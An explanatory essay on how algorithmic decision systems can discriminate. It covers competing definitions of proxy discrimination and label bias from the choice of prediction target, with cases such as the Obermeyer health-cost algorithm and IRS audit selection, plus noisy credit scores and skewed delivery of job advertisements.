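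The historical view is also broader than it looks. Hellman notes that under it, income would count as a proxy for race, because past discrimination helps explain who has a high income. A bank would then have to treat income as though it were race, even though income is one of the most obviously relevant facts about a borrower.

### What the decision-maker intended

In American constitutional law, the test is purpose. The leading case is *Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, and 97.7 percent of veterans at the time were men. The Supreme Court held that this would be disparate treatment by sex only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court found no such purpose and upheld the law.

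There is a good case for this approach. Legislators who want to thank soldiers and legislators who want to keep women out of office might pass the same statute, but most people would judge them differently. The Court made a similar distinction for private employers in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), in which a company had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest. Years of service correlate with age but are distinct from it. The Court said that pension status could be a proxy for age if an employer used it because it assumed that workers with that status were likely to be older.

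Looking at intentions also catches some cases that statistics miss. An employer who wants to avoid hiring immigrants might reject everyone with a certain hobby, mistakenly believing that immigrants favour it. The hobby isn't correlated with origin and has no relevant history, but the employer is plainly trying to discriminate. Tschantz observes that "bigots get to think proxies into existence" if beliefs are enough to make a feature a proxy.

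However, this approach leaves almost nothing to object to in machine learning. The insurer, the bank and the employer all asked their software for accurate predictions, and none chose a feature to exclude anyone. So the Facebook group, the postcode and the women's colleges would not be proxies.

An intention test can also cover attempts to help a disadvantaged group. If a university prefers applicants whose parents have no degree because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students, it has chosen a neutral feature for its correlation with race. American lawyers disagree about whether that makes the preference unlawful. Somin and Wilcox (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*, argue that governments break the law if they use proxies to avoid scrutiny of racial preferences in contracting, and federal guidance from July 2025 takes a similar position on intentional proxies.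 Hellman has defended such university preferences. If intention were both necessary and sufficient, the university's preference would count as a proxy for race, while the bank's postcode rule would not.

### Why the definitions disagree

| Feature | Statistical | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, for genetic information | Yes | No | No |
| Postcode, for race | Partly | Yes | No, unless the bank chose it to exclude people by race |
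| Women's college, for sex | Yes, if adding sex removes the penalty | Yes | No |
| Veteran status, for sex | No | Yes | No, according to *Feeney* |

Someone who thinks the Massachusetts preference for veterans discriminated against women has a reason to reject the statistical and intentional definitions of a proxy, and someone who thinks it was a fair reward for service has a reason to reject the historical one.

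Hellman concludes that arguing over examples cannot settle which definition is right. People use the word "proxy" in all these ways, and each use is reasonable as a description. When people consider the Facebook group, they usually want to know whether the insurer's use of it should face the same demands for justification as the use of genetic data. This is a moral or legal question, and Hellman thinks the answer depends on what discrimination is and why certain attributes deserve protection.

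The philosopher Lily Hu distinguishes the view that discrimination depends on the reasons a decision-maker had in mind from the view that it depends on what caused the decision. In Hellman's example, Jack sincerely believes that race is irrelevant to hiring, but he unknowingly rates Jamal's application lower because Jamal is Black. Jack discriminated by race according to the view based on causes, but not according to the view based on reasons. The view based on reasons leads to the intentional definition of a proxy and leaves almost no room for proxies in machine learning, since software has no reasons of its own. The view based on causes is compatible with all three definitions.

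Hellman prefers the view based on causes. She thinks race and sex deserve protection because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them, so a feature should count as a proxy if the protected attribute helps to cause the decision and using the feature conveys a similar message. Rejecting Wellesley graduates conveys much the same message as rejecting women, so attendance counts as a proxy. Postcode is less clear-cut, but the public memory of redlining gives rejection by postcode some of the same meaning as rejection by race. A preference for students whose parents have no degree does not count, because it demeans nobody.

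This has an awkward consequence for models with many features. In the example of the biased managers, twenty traits together stood in for group membership. Such traits may have no social meaning, and nobody may ever notice the combination, so it is hard to see what message its use sends. But the group loses almost as much as before. Alexander and Cole, two legal scholars whose work Tschantz discusses, similarly hesitated in 1997 to condemn hidden proxies because, unlike the open use of race, they do not reinforce contempt for the group, at least until someone discovers them. That seems a weak reason to give someone who lost a job because of a hidden proxy.

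Tschantz doubts that a single definition is possible. He breaks proxy discrimination into several elements, including whether the feature can predict the attribute, whether the model uses the feature, whether the groups end up with different results, and whether the model uses the feature because of its link to the attribute. The label fits better when more of these elements are present and when they are stronger. He finds no set of them that is clearly both necessary and sufficient, and concludes that the term names a "cluster of concerns". He argues that a ban on proxies would need an artificially narrow definition, because otherwise it would rule out almost all classification.

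This conclusion is the most convincing, but it gives little help to someone deciding which features to keep. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the same difficulty for programmers who try to remove every proxy for race and find that they do not know what to remove. Software that searches a model for proxies also has to use some definition of a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much "proxy power" a feature may have. Caps would suit a property that comes in degrees, but lawmakers would still have to choose how to measure it.

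### Which features an analyst has to defend

Each definition would give an analyst at the bank different work. If correlation were enough, the bank would have to defend nearly every feature in its model. Under the statistical definition, the analyst would fit the model with and without race and defend the features whose coefficients change. That requires data on race, which the bank may not have. The historical definition calls for research into why a feature is linked to race, which analyzing the bank's own data cannot replace. Under the intentional definition, the analyst would mainly need a record of why the bank chose each feature, and features that the software selected for accuracy would rarely need defending as proxies.

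The label also affects how strong the defence must be. American law demands a much heavier justification for disparate treatment than for disparate impact, so a bank would find it harder to defend using postcodes if a court treated postcode as race. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that some algorithmic decisions may amount to direct discrimination under European Union law, which generally allows no defence of objective justification for it. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, would put some cases of algorithmic discrimination into a third category.

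The choice matters most for unintended proxies. Prince and Schwarcz wrote in 2020 that people in the United States who are harmed by one usually have to argue disparate impact. Federal law allowed that argument in employment and housing, but state insurance law generally did not. Even where the argument is available, the company can often answer that the feature predicts something it has a legitimate interest in. For an accurate model this is true almost by definition, even when the feature predicts the target only because it reveals the protected attribute.

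A feature can also cause harm without being a proxy under most of these definitions. DUO's weighting for type of education raised the scores of many students with a migration background, but there is no evidence that DUO intended this. Type of education also predicted misuse poorly, so it had little predictive power that could have come from its correlation with students' origin.

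## How can the choice of what to predict discriminate?

In the example of the biased managers, the company wanted to find people who were good at the job, but it trained its model on managers' ratings. Analysts make substitutions like this in most projects, because they rarely have a record of what they want to predict. A hospital wants to know who needs care, but its files show what care people received and what it cost. A police force wants to predict crime, but it records arrests.

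An imperfect substitute can still be fair. If spending on care varied randomly around need in the same way for everyone, the predictions would still be right on average for each group. The problem is label bias, a systematic difference between groups in how the recorded target relates to what the analyst cares about. For instance, if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there.

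### When a biased target reaches the scores

Suppose a hospital has a programme for patients who need a lot of care, and need runs from 0 to 15 points. Patients in group A spend 1,000 a year for each point of need. Patients in group B, who have more trouble getting to a doctor, spend 700. Nobody's need changes from year to year, so last year's spending predicts next year's exactly. The hospital admits anyone to the programme if their predicted spending is at least 7,000.

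A patient in group A gets in with a need of 7. A patient in group B with the same need has predicted spending of 4,900, which is too low to get in. Patients in group B get in only once their need reaches 10. The model always predicts spending correctly, so checking its predictions against the hospital's accounts would reveal no errors.

The bias disappears if the hospital keeps this target but replaces the past-spending feature with a medical test that measures need exactly. Suppose each group makes up half of the patients at every level of need. The test doesn't reveal a patient's group, so the model predicts the average of 850 per point of need for everyone. Both groups now get in at a need of about 8.2 (7,000 / 850). If the hospital then adds features that reveal group membership, the model predicts 1,000 per point for one group and 700 for the other, and the old thresholds return.

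| Features | Group A gets in at | Group B gets in at |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Exact test of need | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Exact test of need, plus features that reveal the group | 7.0 | 10.0 |

Among people with equal need, a biased target can lower one group's scores relative to the other's only if the distribution of features differs between the groups. A well-trained model's score is the average value of the target among people with the same features. If the features have the same distribution in both groups at every level of need, then so do the scores, however biased the target is.

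Past spending meets this condition even though it predicts group membership poorly. Someone who spent 7,000 could be in group A with a need of 7 or in group B with a need of 10. If all levels of need are equally common in both groups, spending separates the groups with an AUC of only 0.65. But among patients with the same need, it separates them perfectly and passes the full 30 percent spending gap on to the predictions. An analyst who only tests how well the features predict the protected attribute could easily miss this.

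In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues introduced label bias into the target by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They also strengthened the proxies by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute, or weakened them by removing the features that best predicted it. They left the outcomes in the test data unchanged so they could see the harm. Organisations seldom have such clean test data. Theirs usually come from the same records as the training data, so a model that reproduces the bias in those records will look accurate.

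### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a real case very close to this example, a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

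The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest of the top 45 percent, the patient's own doctor considered whether the programme would help.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients reported their own race. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, and the comparison group was patients who identified only as White. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's results, but this team had the algorithm's features, target and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health, so they could compare the scores with both illness and cost.

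At the cut-off for automatic admission, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

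Both results are possible because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and relationships with doctors. In an earlier trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, the patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

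The researchers then trained three new models on the same features, still without race, and changed only the target. They compared the patients whom each model placed in its top 3 percent:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
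| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness among its patients, which better suits the purpose of a programme for sick people.

The paper's best-known estimate is higher, with the Black share of those who qualify automatically rising from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the bias were removed. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance, so the 26.7 percent figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

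Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product, but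 the paper doesn't establish that hospitals ever received the corrected scores.

### Choosing which tax errors to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays the earned income tax credit to American workers with low and middle incomes, and audits some of the people who claim it. The IRS doesn't record race, and its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate in 2023 that it doesn't consider race when choosing whom to audit.

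In 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on 148 million anonymised tax returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023). The resulting paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The figure is a range because the researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses.

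Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers. But by the researchers' preferred calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the gap, while 70 to 73 percent comes from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. Other ways of dividing the gap put that larger share as low as 32 percent. According to Fortune (2024), Black taxpayers made 21 percent of claims for the credit and faced 43 percent of the audits of those claims.

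Larger tax debts do not explain the gap among claimants. Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported their tax by similar amounts and found that the IRS had audited the Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

The researchers suspected that the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. A claimant can underpay by claiming too much credit or by hiding income, and public documents describe the main selection program as a search for people who aren't entitled to credits. Ordinary audits could not show what the IRS would have found on returns it didn't audit, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the agency had audited at random. They trained one model to predict the amount of overclaimed credit and another to predict the total amount of unpaid tax, whatever the cause. They then used each model to select 1.45 percent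 of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited. For comparison, they also selected the returns with the largest actual amounts, as if the IRS had known them in advance.

| Basis for choosing returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's own selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credit | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credit | 2.31% | 1.23% |
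| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicts overclaimed credit comes close to reproducing the real disparity. The details of the IRS's selection are confidential, so this match is fairly strong but indirect evidence about its target. Changing the model's target to total unpaid tax reverses the gap, and it would audit other claimants 3.8 times as often as Black claimants.

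The reversal happens because the groups tend to make different errors. About 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of others had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure is part of the reason, since the rules prevent people from claiming the child of a partner they live with but haven't married. Such an error involves a limited amount, because the credit was at most $6,143 in 2014. Hidden business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

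The hospital case used medical costs, which are a poor measure of illness, whereas an overclaimed credit is a real loss to the government. If the IRS cares about all unpaid tax, overclaimed credits are a biased target. If it has a good reason to care more about credits, the disparity follows from that policy, which the agency has to defend. The emphasis on the credit dates from 1997, when House Republicans agreed to preserve its funding in return for stricter enforcement. An advisory subcommittee's letter, published by the Treasury Department (2024), says that reports about improper payments later led Congress and two federal watchdogs to press for more audits of claimants. But according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

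The target explains only part of the gap. Perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed would still have left a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of about 2. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54 percent of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37 percent of those claimed by others. The researchers tried removing six features from their model for overclaimed credit because the features were distributed very unevenly between the groups. The gap shrank substantially, and the model still detected about as much overclaimed credit.

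An agency can also choose between predicting whether a return contains an error and predicting how much tax it underreports. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using the same random audits but looking at income instead of race. Models that predicted whether a taxpayer had underreported by at least $200 prioritized likely errors, even small ones. Predicting the amount moved audits towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. For race, Elzayn and colleagues found that the effect of this choice depended on whether the models predicted overclaimed credit or all unpaid tax.

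Cost is the main practical objection to changing the target. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom it can usually check by post. Switching the target from overclaimed credit to all unpaid tax would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3 to 93 percent and make auditing the same number of claimants cost almost ten times as much. But the average error on the selected returns would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, an increase far larger than the extra cost per audit. The IRS would still need the staff to do these audits, and some of the money it found might be hard to collect. Black and colleagues found that if the IRS instead looked for the highest return on each dollar spent on audits, nearly all the audits would fall on people with lower incomes.

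In a September letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings, and that tests of its first changes suggested they would reduce the disparity while increasing the return on audits. The following year it cut new audits of the credit by 53 percent, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, though many fathers' details were still missing. It planned trials of two machine-learning models, one to select returns by eligibility for credits and the other to find errors in business expenses. The second trial started in August 2024.

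The second trial follows the study's findings most closely, but by May 2025 the IRS had no results to report. TIGTA pointed out that the IRS also had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Cutting the number of audits is a weak remedy on its own. If the IRS had cut its 2014 audits of claimants by 53 percent without changing how it chose them, audit rates would have fallen to about 1.4 percent for Black claimants and 0.5 percent for others. Fewer people would have faced an unnecessary audit, and the gap in percentage points would have roughly halved. But Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

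### If no better target is available

Organisations often reply that they have to predict what they can measure, and some would add that the recorded outcome is what they want to know. The health algorithm's manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten such tools by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent medical crises that lead to expensive emergency care. Avoidable costs would therefore be a better target even for a hospital that cared only about money, and predicting them instead raised the Black share of the top 3 percent from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

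That comparison took little work because the hospital already had the data for all three targets. An analyst can usually do the same by training a model on each plausible target and checking whom each one selects. If the models are about equally useful but select very different people, the choice of target needs a justification.

The alternatives may be biased too. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients, although they were sicker. A count of diagnosed conditions may therefore understate their illness. This is a good reason to also check the scores against blood pressure and laboratory results, as the researchers did. These measurements require a visit too, but they depend less on a doctor's judgement.

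An organisation can sometimes measure what it cares about in a small random sample when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. The IRS's random audits, which check a return almost line by line, made up only about 2 percent of its audits for 2014. Without them, nobody could have compared the two targets reliably. The sample has to be large enough, however, and DUO's was too small.

If the analyst cannot get even a sample, they can try removing the features that pass on the bias. In the worked example, replacing past spending with a direct test of need made the thresholds equal, although the target was still biased. In practice, few features are as free of bias as that test, and removing the biased ones may make the model less accurate.

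The analyst can also calculate how much the results depend on the unknown bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend this kind of sensitivity test for unobservable quantities in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. Suppose the hospital doesn't know how much less group B spends at equal need, but experts think the difference is between 10 and 40 percent. With past spending as the feature, patients in group B qualify at a need of between 7.8 and 11.7, compared with 7 for group A. If the hospital can't defend a threshold of 11.7, it has a reason not to rely on the score alone.

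Arrests are harder to replace as a target than medical costs because no laboratory test or random audit can establish who has committed a crime. A police force could instead predict the crimes that victims report, which depend less on where it sends patrols. But people who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, so this target could understate crime in the neighbourhoods where arrests overstate it.

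## How can the sample, the measurements or the use of a score discriminate?

Even a model with the right target can be less accurate for one group than for another. Its training data may include few members of that group, omit people rejected under an earlier rule, or contain poor information about some people. The way the scores are used can then add another disparity. The list of features may look harmless in all these cases.

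### Too few examples of one group

Suppose a company predicts job performance from a test, and 90 percent of its training data come from group A and 10 percent from group B. Both groups have the same average performance and the same average and spread of test scores. But each extra test point is associated with 2 more points of performance in group A and only 1 in group B. A regression that leaves out group membership fits a single slope of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. For someone who scores 10 points below average on the test, the prediction is 1 point too high in group A and 9 points too low in group B.

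If the company collected equal numbers of examples from both groups, the slope would be 1.5 and both errors would be 5 points. More data from group B would therefore shift some of the error to group A, and only a model that can tell the groups apart could remove the error. If the test worked the same way in both groups, however, a model trained only on group A would predict just as well for group B. Having few examples from one group does the most harm when the features relate to the target differently in the two groups.

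Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest that this is less common than many people assume. The researchers removed up to 100 percent of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. In separate runs, they left the group in and added label bias by changing some of its favourable outcomes. Among people whose recorded outcome was favourable, they then compared how often the model predicted that outcome in each group. The table gives the gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons. Its last column shows how well the other features predict group membership.

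| Outcome and groups | Original data | Group removed | A fifth of outcomes changed | All outcomes changed | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried and married | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Disease on chest x-ray, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| No reoffending, Black and White defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
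| Employment, other races and White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing every woman from the income data did no more harm than changing a fifth of the women's favourable outcomes. Removing the group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, and it narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people. Changing outcomes, a form of label bias, did the most harm where the other features revealed the group almost perfectly, as the formula d × R² predicts. It had less effect when the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time.

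They also conclude that if the outcomes are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin. With a fifth of the outcomes changed, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only for unmarried people. The test data were also the original records, with whatever bias they already contained. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise saving scarce, reliable data on a small group for testing the model, since nobody can measure an error rate for people who are missing from the test.

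An analyst who finds that a model is less accurate for one group can give that group's records more weight, or fit a separate model for the group, to check whether under-representation caused the gap. If neither narrows the gap, something else caused it.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 percent. It believes that 20 percent of taxi drivers would default, when the true figure is 5 percent, and it makes the opposite mistake about shopkeepers. It lends to the shopkeepers, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. But it never lends to the taxi drivers, so it never sees the repayments that would prove it wrong. Mistakes that lead to refusals can therefore last indefinitely, and a new model trained on the lender's own loans has no data to correct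 them. If most taxi drivers in the city are immigrants, the mistake continues to keep immigrants from getting loans.

Missing outcomes can also make a group look less risky than it is. If loan officers approved only the most convincing applicants from one neighbourhood, the repayment records will cover only those borrowers, who will have repaid better than their neighbours would have. Whether the records understate or overstate a group's risk depends on how the officers chose whom to approve.

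Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for attempts to fill in the missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this with credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. Most people who fail to get a mortgage have other debts, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Among people who did get a mortgage, this measure was a good guide to mortgage default. But the records do not show refusals directly, so Blattner and Nelson counted applicants who had no new mortgage within three quarters as rejected, which includes people who changed their minds.

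Their second method used the examinations in which US regulators check whether banks lend to their whole community. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination, so they accept some people they would normally refuse. The repayments of these extra borrowers show how risky applicants near the cut-off are.

A lender can get the same information by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off. If members of one group default much less often than their scores predicted, the old refusals were mistaken. The lender has to accept some losses to find out, just as the IRS pays for random audits that may find nothing.

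### Thin files and noisy scores

A lender may have the right outcomes for everyone and still know less about some applicants than others. Suppose creditworthiness averages 50 points in two groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Credit files record it with random error. The error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B, whose files contain fewer past loans. A sensible lender relies less on a less reliable file, and its best estimate is

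estimate = 50 + w × (recorded value − 50),

where w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. This gives 100 / 125 = 0.8 for group A and 100 / 200 = 0.5 for group B.

Two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, both have a true value of 65 and files that show exactly 65. The lender estimates 62 for the first and 57.5 for the second. With a cut-off of 60, it accepts the first and refuses the second. Among all applicants with a true value of 65, 69 percent of those in group A get a loan, compared with 31 percent of those in group B. This happens even if the lender doesn't know anyone's group, because the number of past loans in a file shows how reliable the file is.

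Noise also pulls weak applicants' scores up towards the average. With a cut-off of 40, the lender would approve 92 percent of group B and 87 percent of group A. Noisier files therefore reduce a group's approval rate when the cut-off is above the group's average and raise it when the cut-off is below that average.

Blattner and Nelson found such a difference in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score. Its AUC for predicting default was 7 percent lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. They estimated minority status from names and addresses. To find the cause, they built their own models from the credit records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features. They tried separate models for each group, and also reweighting the data so that a small group counted as much as a large one. They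 report that neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap in accuracy, which is strong evidence against under-representation as the main cause.

Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, a short history, a past default or only one type of credit. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no record of default. Some of them may have borrowed from lenders that don't report missed payments, or may have had incomes too unstable for default to be predicted well from any file. Better data could fill in the missed payments but might not make default easier to predict for people with unstable incomes.

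The researchers then estimated how much this noise affects mortgage approvals. In their model of the market, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to applicants whose refusal had been an economic mistake. These figures depend on simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed errors and no changes in interest rates, so the difference in accuracy is better established than its effect on approvals.

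Noise also makes bias harder to detect. Among people with the same credit score, default rates often differ between groups, and many researchers have treated this as a sign that the score is biased. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, purely random error produces the same pattern if the groups' true default rates differ. A better sign of unequal noise is that the score ranks people less accurately within one group than within another, even after the analyst reweights the data.

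Some measurement errors always run in the same direction. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over their selection for layoffs, as Ortutay and Olson reported in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026). They allege that Meta relied partly on activity monitoring and performance scores that nobody can build up while on medical or parental leave. Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. If a company added up points over a year, an employee who took four months of leave would end up with two thirds of the points of colleagues who worked at the same pace all year. Comparing points per month worked with the yearly totals would reveal the problem.

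### Who sees a job advertisement

Platforms such as Facebook decide who sees an advertisement by holding an auction each time they have space to fill. On Meta's platforms, each advertisement competes with

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

An advertiser who wants to reach everyone can therefore miss a group because other advertisers bid more for its members or because the platform predicts that they are less likely to respond.

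For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, open to all men and women over 18. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. Yet women's average click rate was higher, at 0.167 percent compared with 0.131 percent for men, and women used Facebook more. The gap in views was unrelated to women's education or employment in each country.

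The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's recommended bids were about 5 cents higher for women, compared with an average of 45 cents for everyone. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44, where men saw the advertisement 38 percent more often than women. Women may be more expensive to reach because they are more likely to buy something after clicking on an advertisement, as they were in data from an online retailer. An algorithm that minimizes the price per click would therefore show the careers advertisement to men more often, because shops had bid up the price of reaching women. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't observe the auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the algorithm's code would not have helped, because it would probably have shown only an attempt to keep costs down.

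Men also accounted for more views than women on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram. The gap was largest on Instagram, with 9,595 views by men and 1,560 by women, but women there also clicked less than half as often as men.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found evidence for both mechanisms on Facebook. They ran the same advertisement with the same target audience at different budgets. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. The advertisement's content had a much stronger effect. With identical targeting, the most extreme audiences were 90 percent male for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs.

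A test showed that these differences didn't depend only on how users reacted. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank square. Facebook still delivered them to different audiences, so its software had probably classified the images and predicted who would respond. Ali and colleagues caution that their results cover only their own advertisements and don't show how skewed job advertisements are on average.

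After a civil rights settlement in 2019, Facebook stopped its audience-finding algorithm from considering sex and age for job, housing and credit advertisements. Leaving out these attributes was not enough, because audiences could still tilt towards men or younger workers, according to ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers*. In an audit reported by The Intercept (2021), Facebook showed advertisements for companies with mostly male staff to more men, and those for companies with mostly female staff to more women. The jobs required the same qualifications, so differences in qualifications do not explain the pattern.

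In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to compare the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and to adjust bids when the two groups differ too much. It later voluntarily extended this system to job and credit advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without the adjustment. In all 18 comparisons by race, the actual audience differed from the estimated eligible audience by more than 10 percentage points without the adjustment and by less than 10 with it.

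The voluntary extension worked much less well. Without the adjustment, an advertisement for a hair product reached an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black. That share fell to 43 to 44 percent when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, but only to 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as employment or credit, far above the roughly 42 percent of the eligible audience who were Black. This is one advertisement shown to three sets of people, so it's weak evidence about job advertisements in general, but it gives little reason to assume that the problem is solved.

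Google's system can produce a skew too, depending on the goal the advertiser sets. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a state agency's search advertisements for a website that helps people start businesses. For 31 weeks in 2024, the agency ran two campaigns that were identical except for their goal. Among users whose sex Google had guessed, men received 55 percent of the views in the campaign that maximised clicks and 49 percent in the one that maximised further clicks within the website. Men clicked on the advertisement more often, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website, which was what the agency wanted.

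One remedy is to set separate advertising budgets for men and women. Facebook rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's attempt to do this because it did not allow advertisers to target a job advertisement at one sex. The state agency could do it on Google, and men's share of views in its click campaign fell to 52 percent. Reaching women still cost more than reaching men, so the same budget reached fewer women.

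Equality bodies in two European countries have ruled against Meta over its algorithm for showing job advertisements. In October 2025, the French rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, a ruling Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" to women, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

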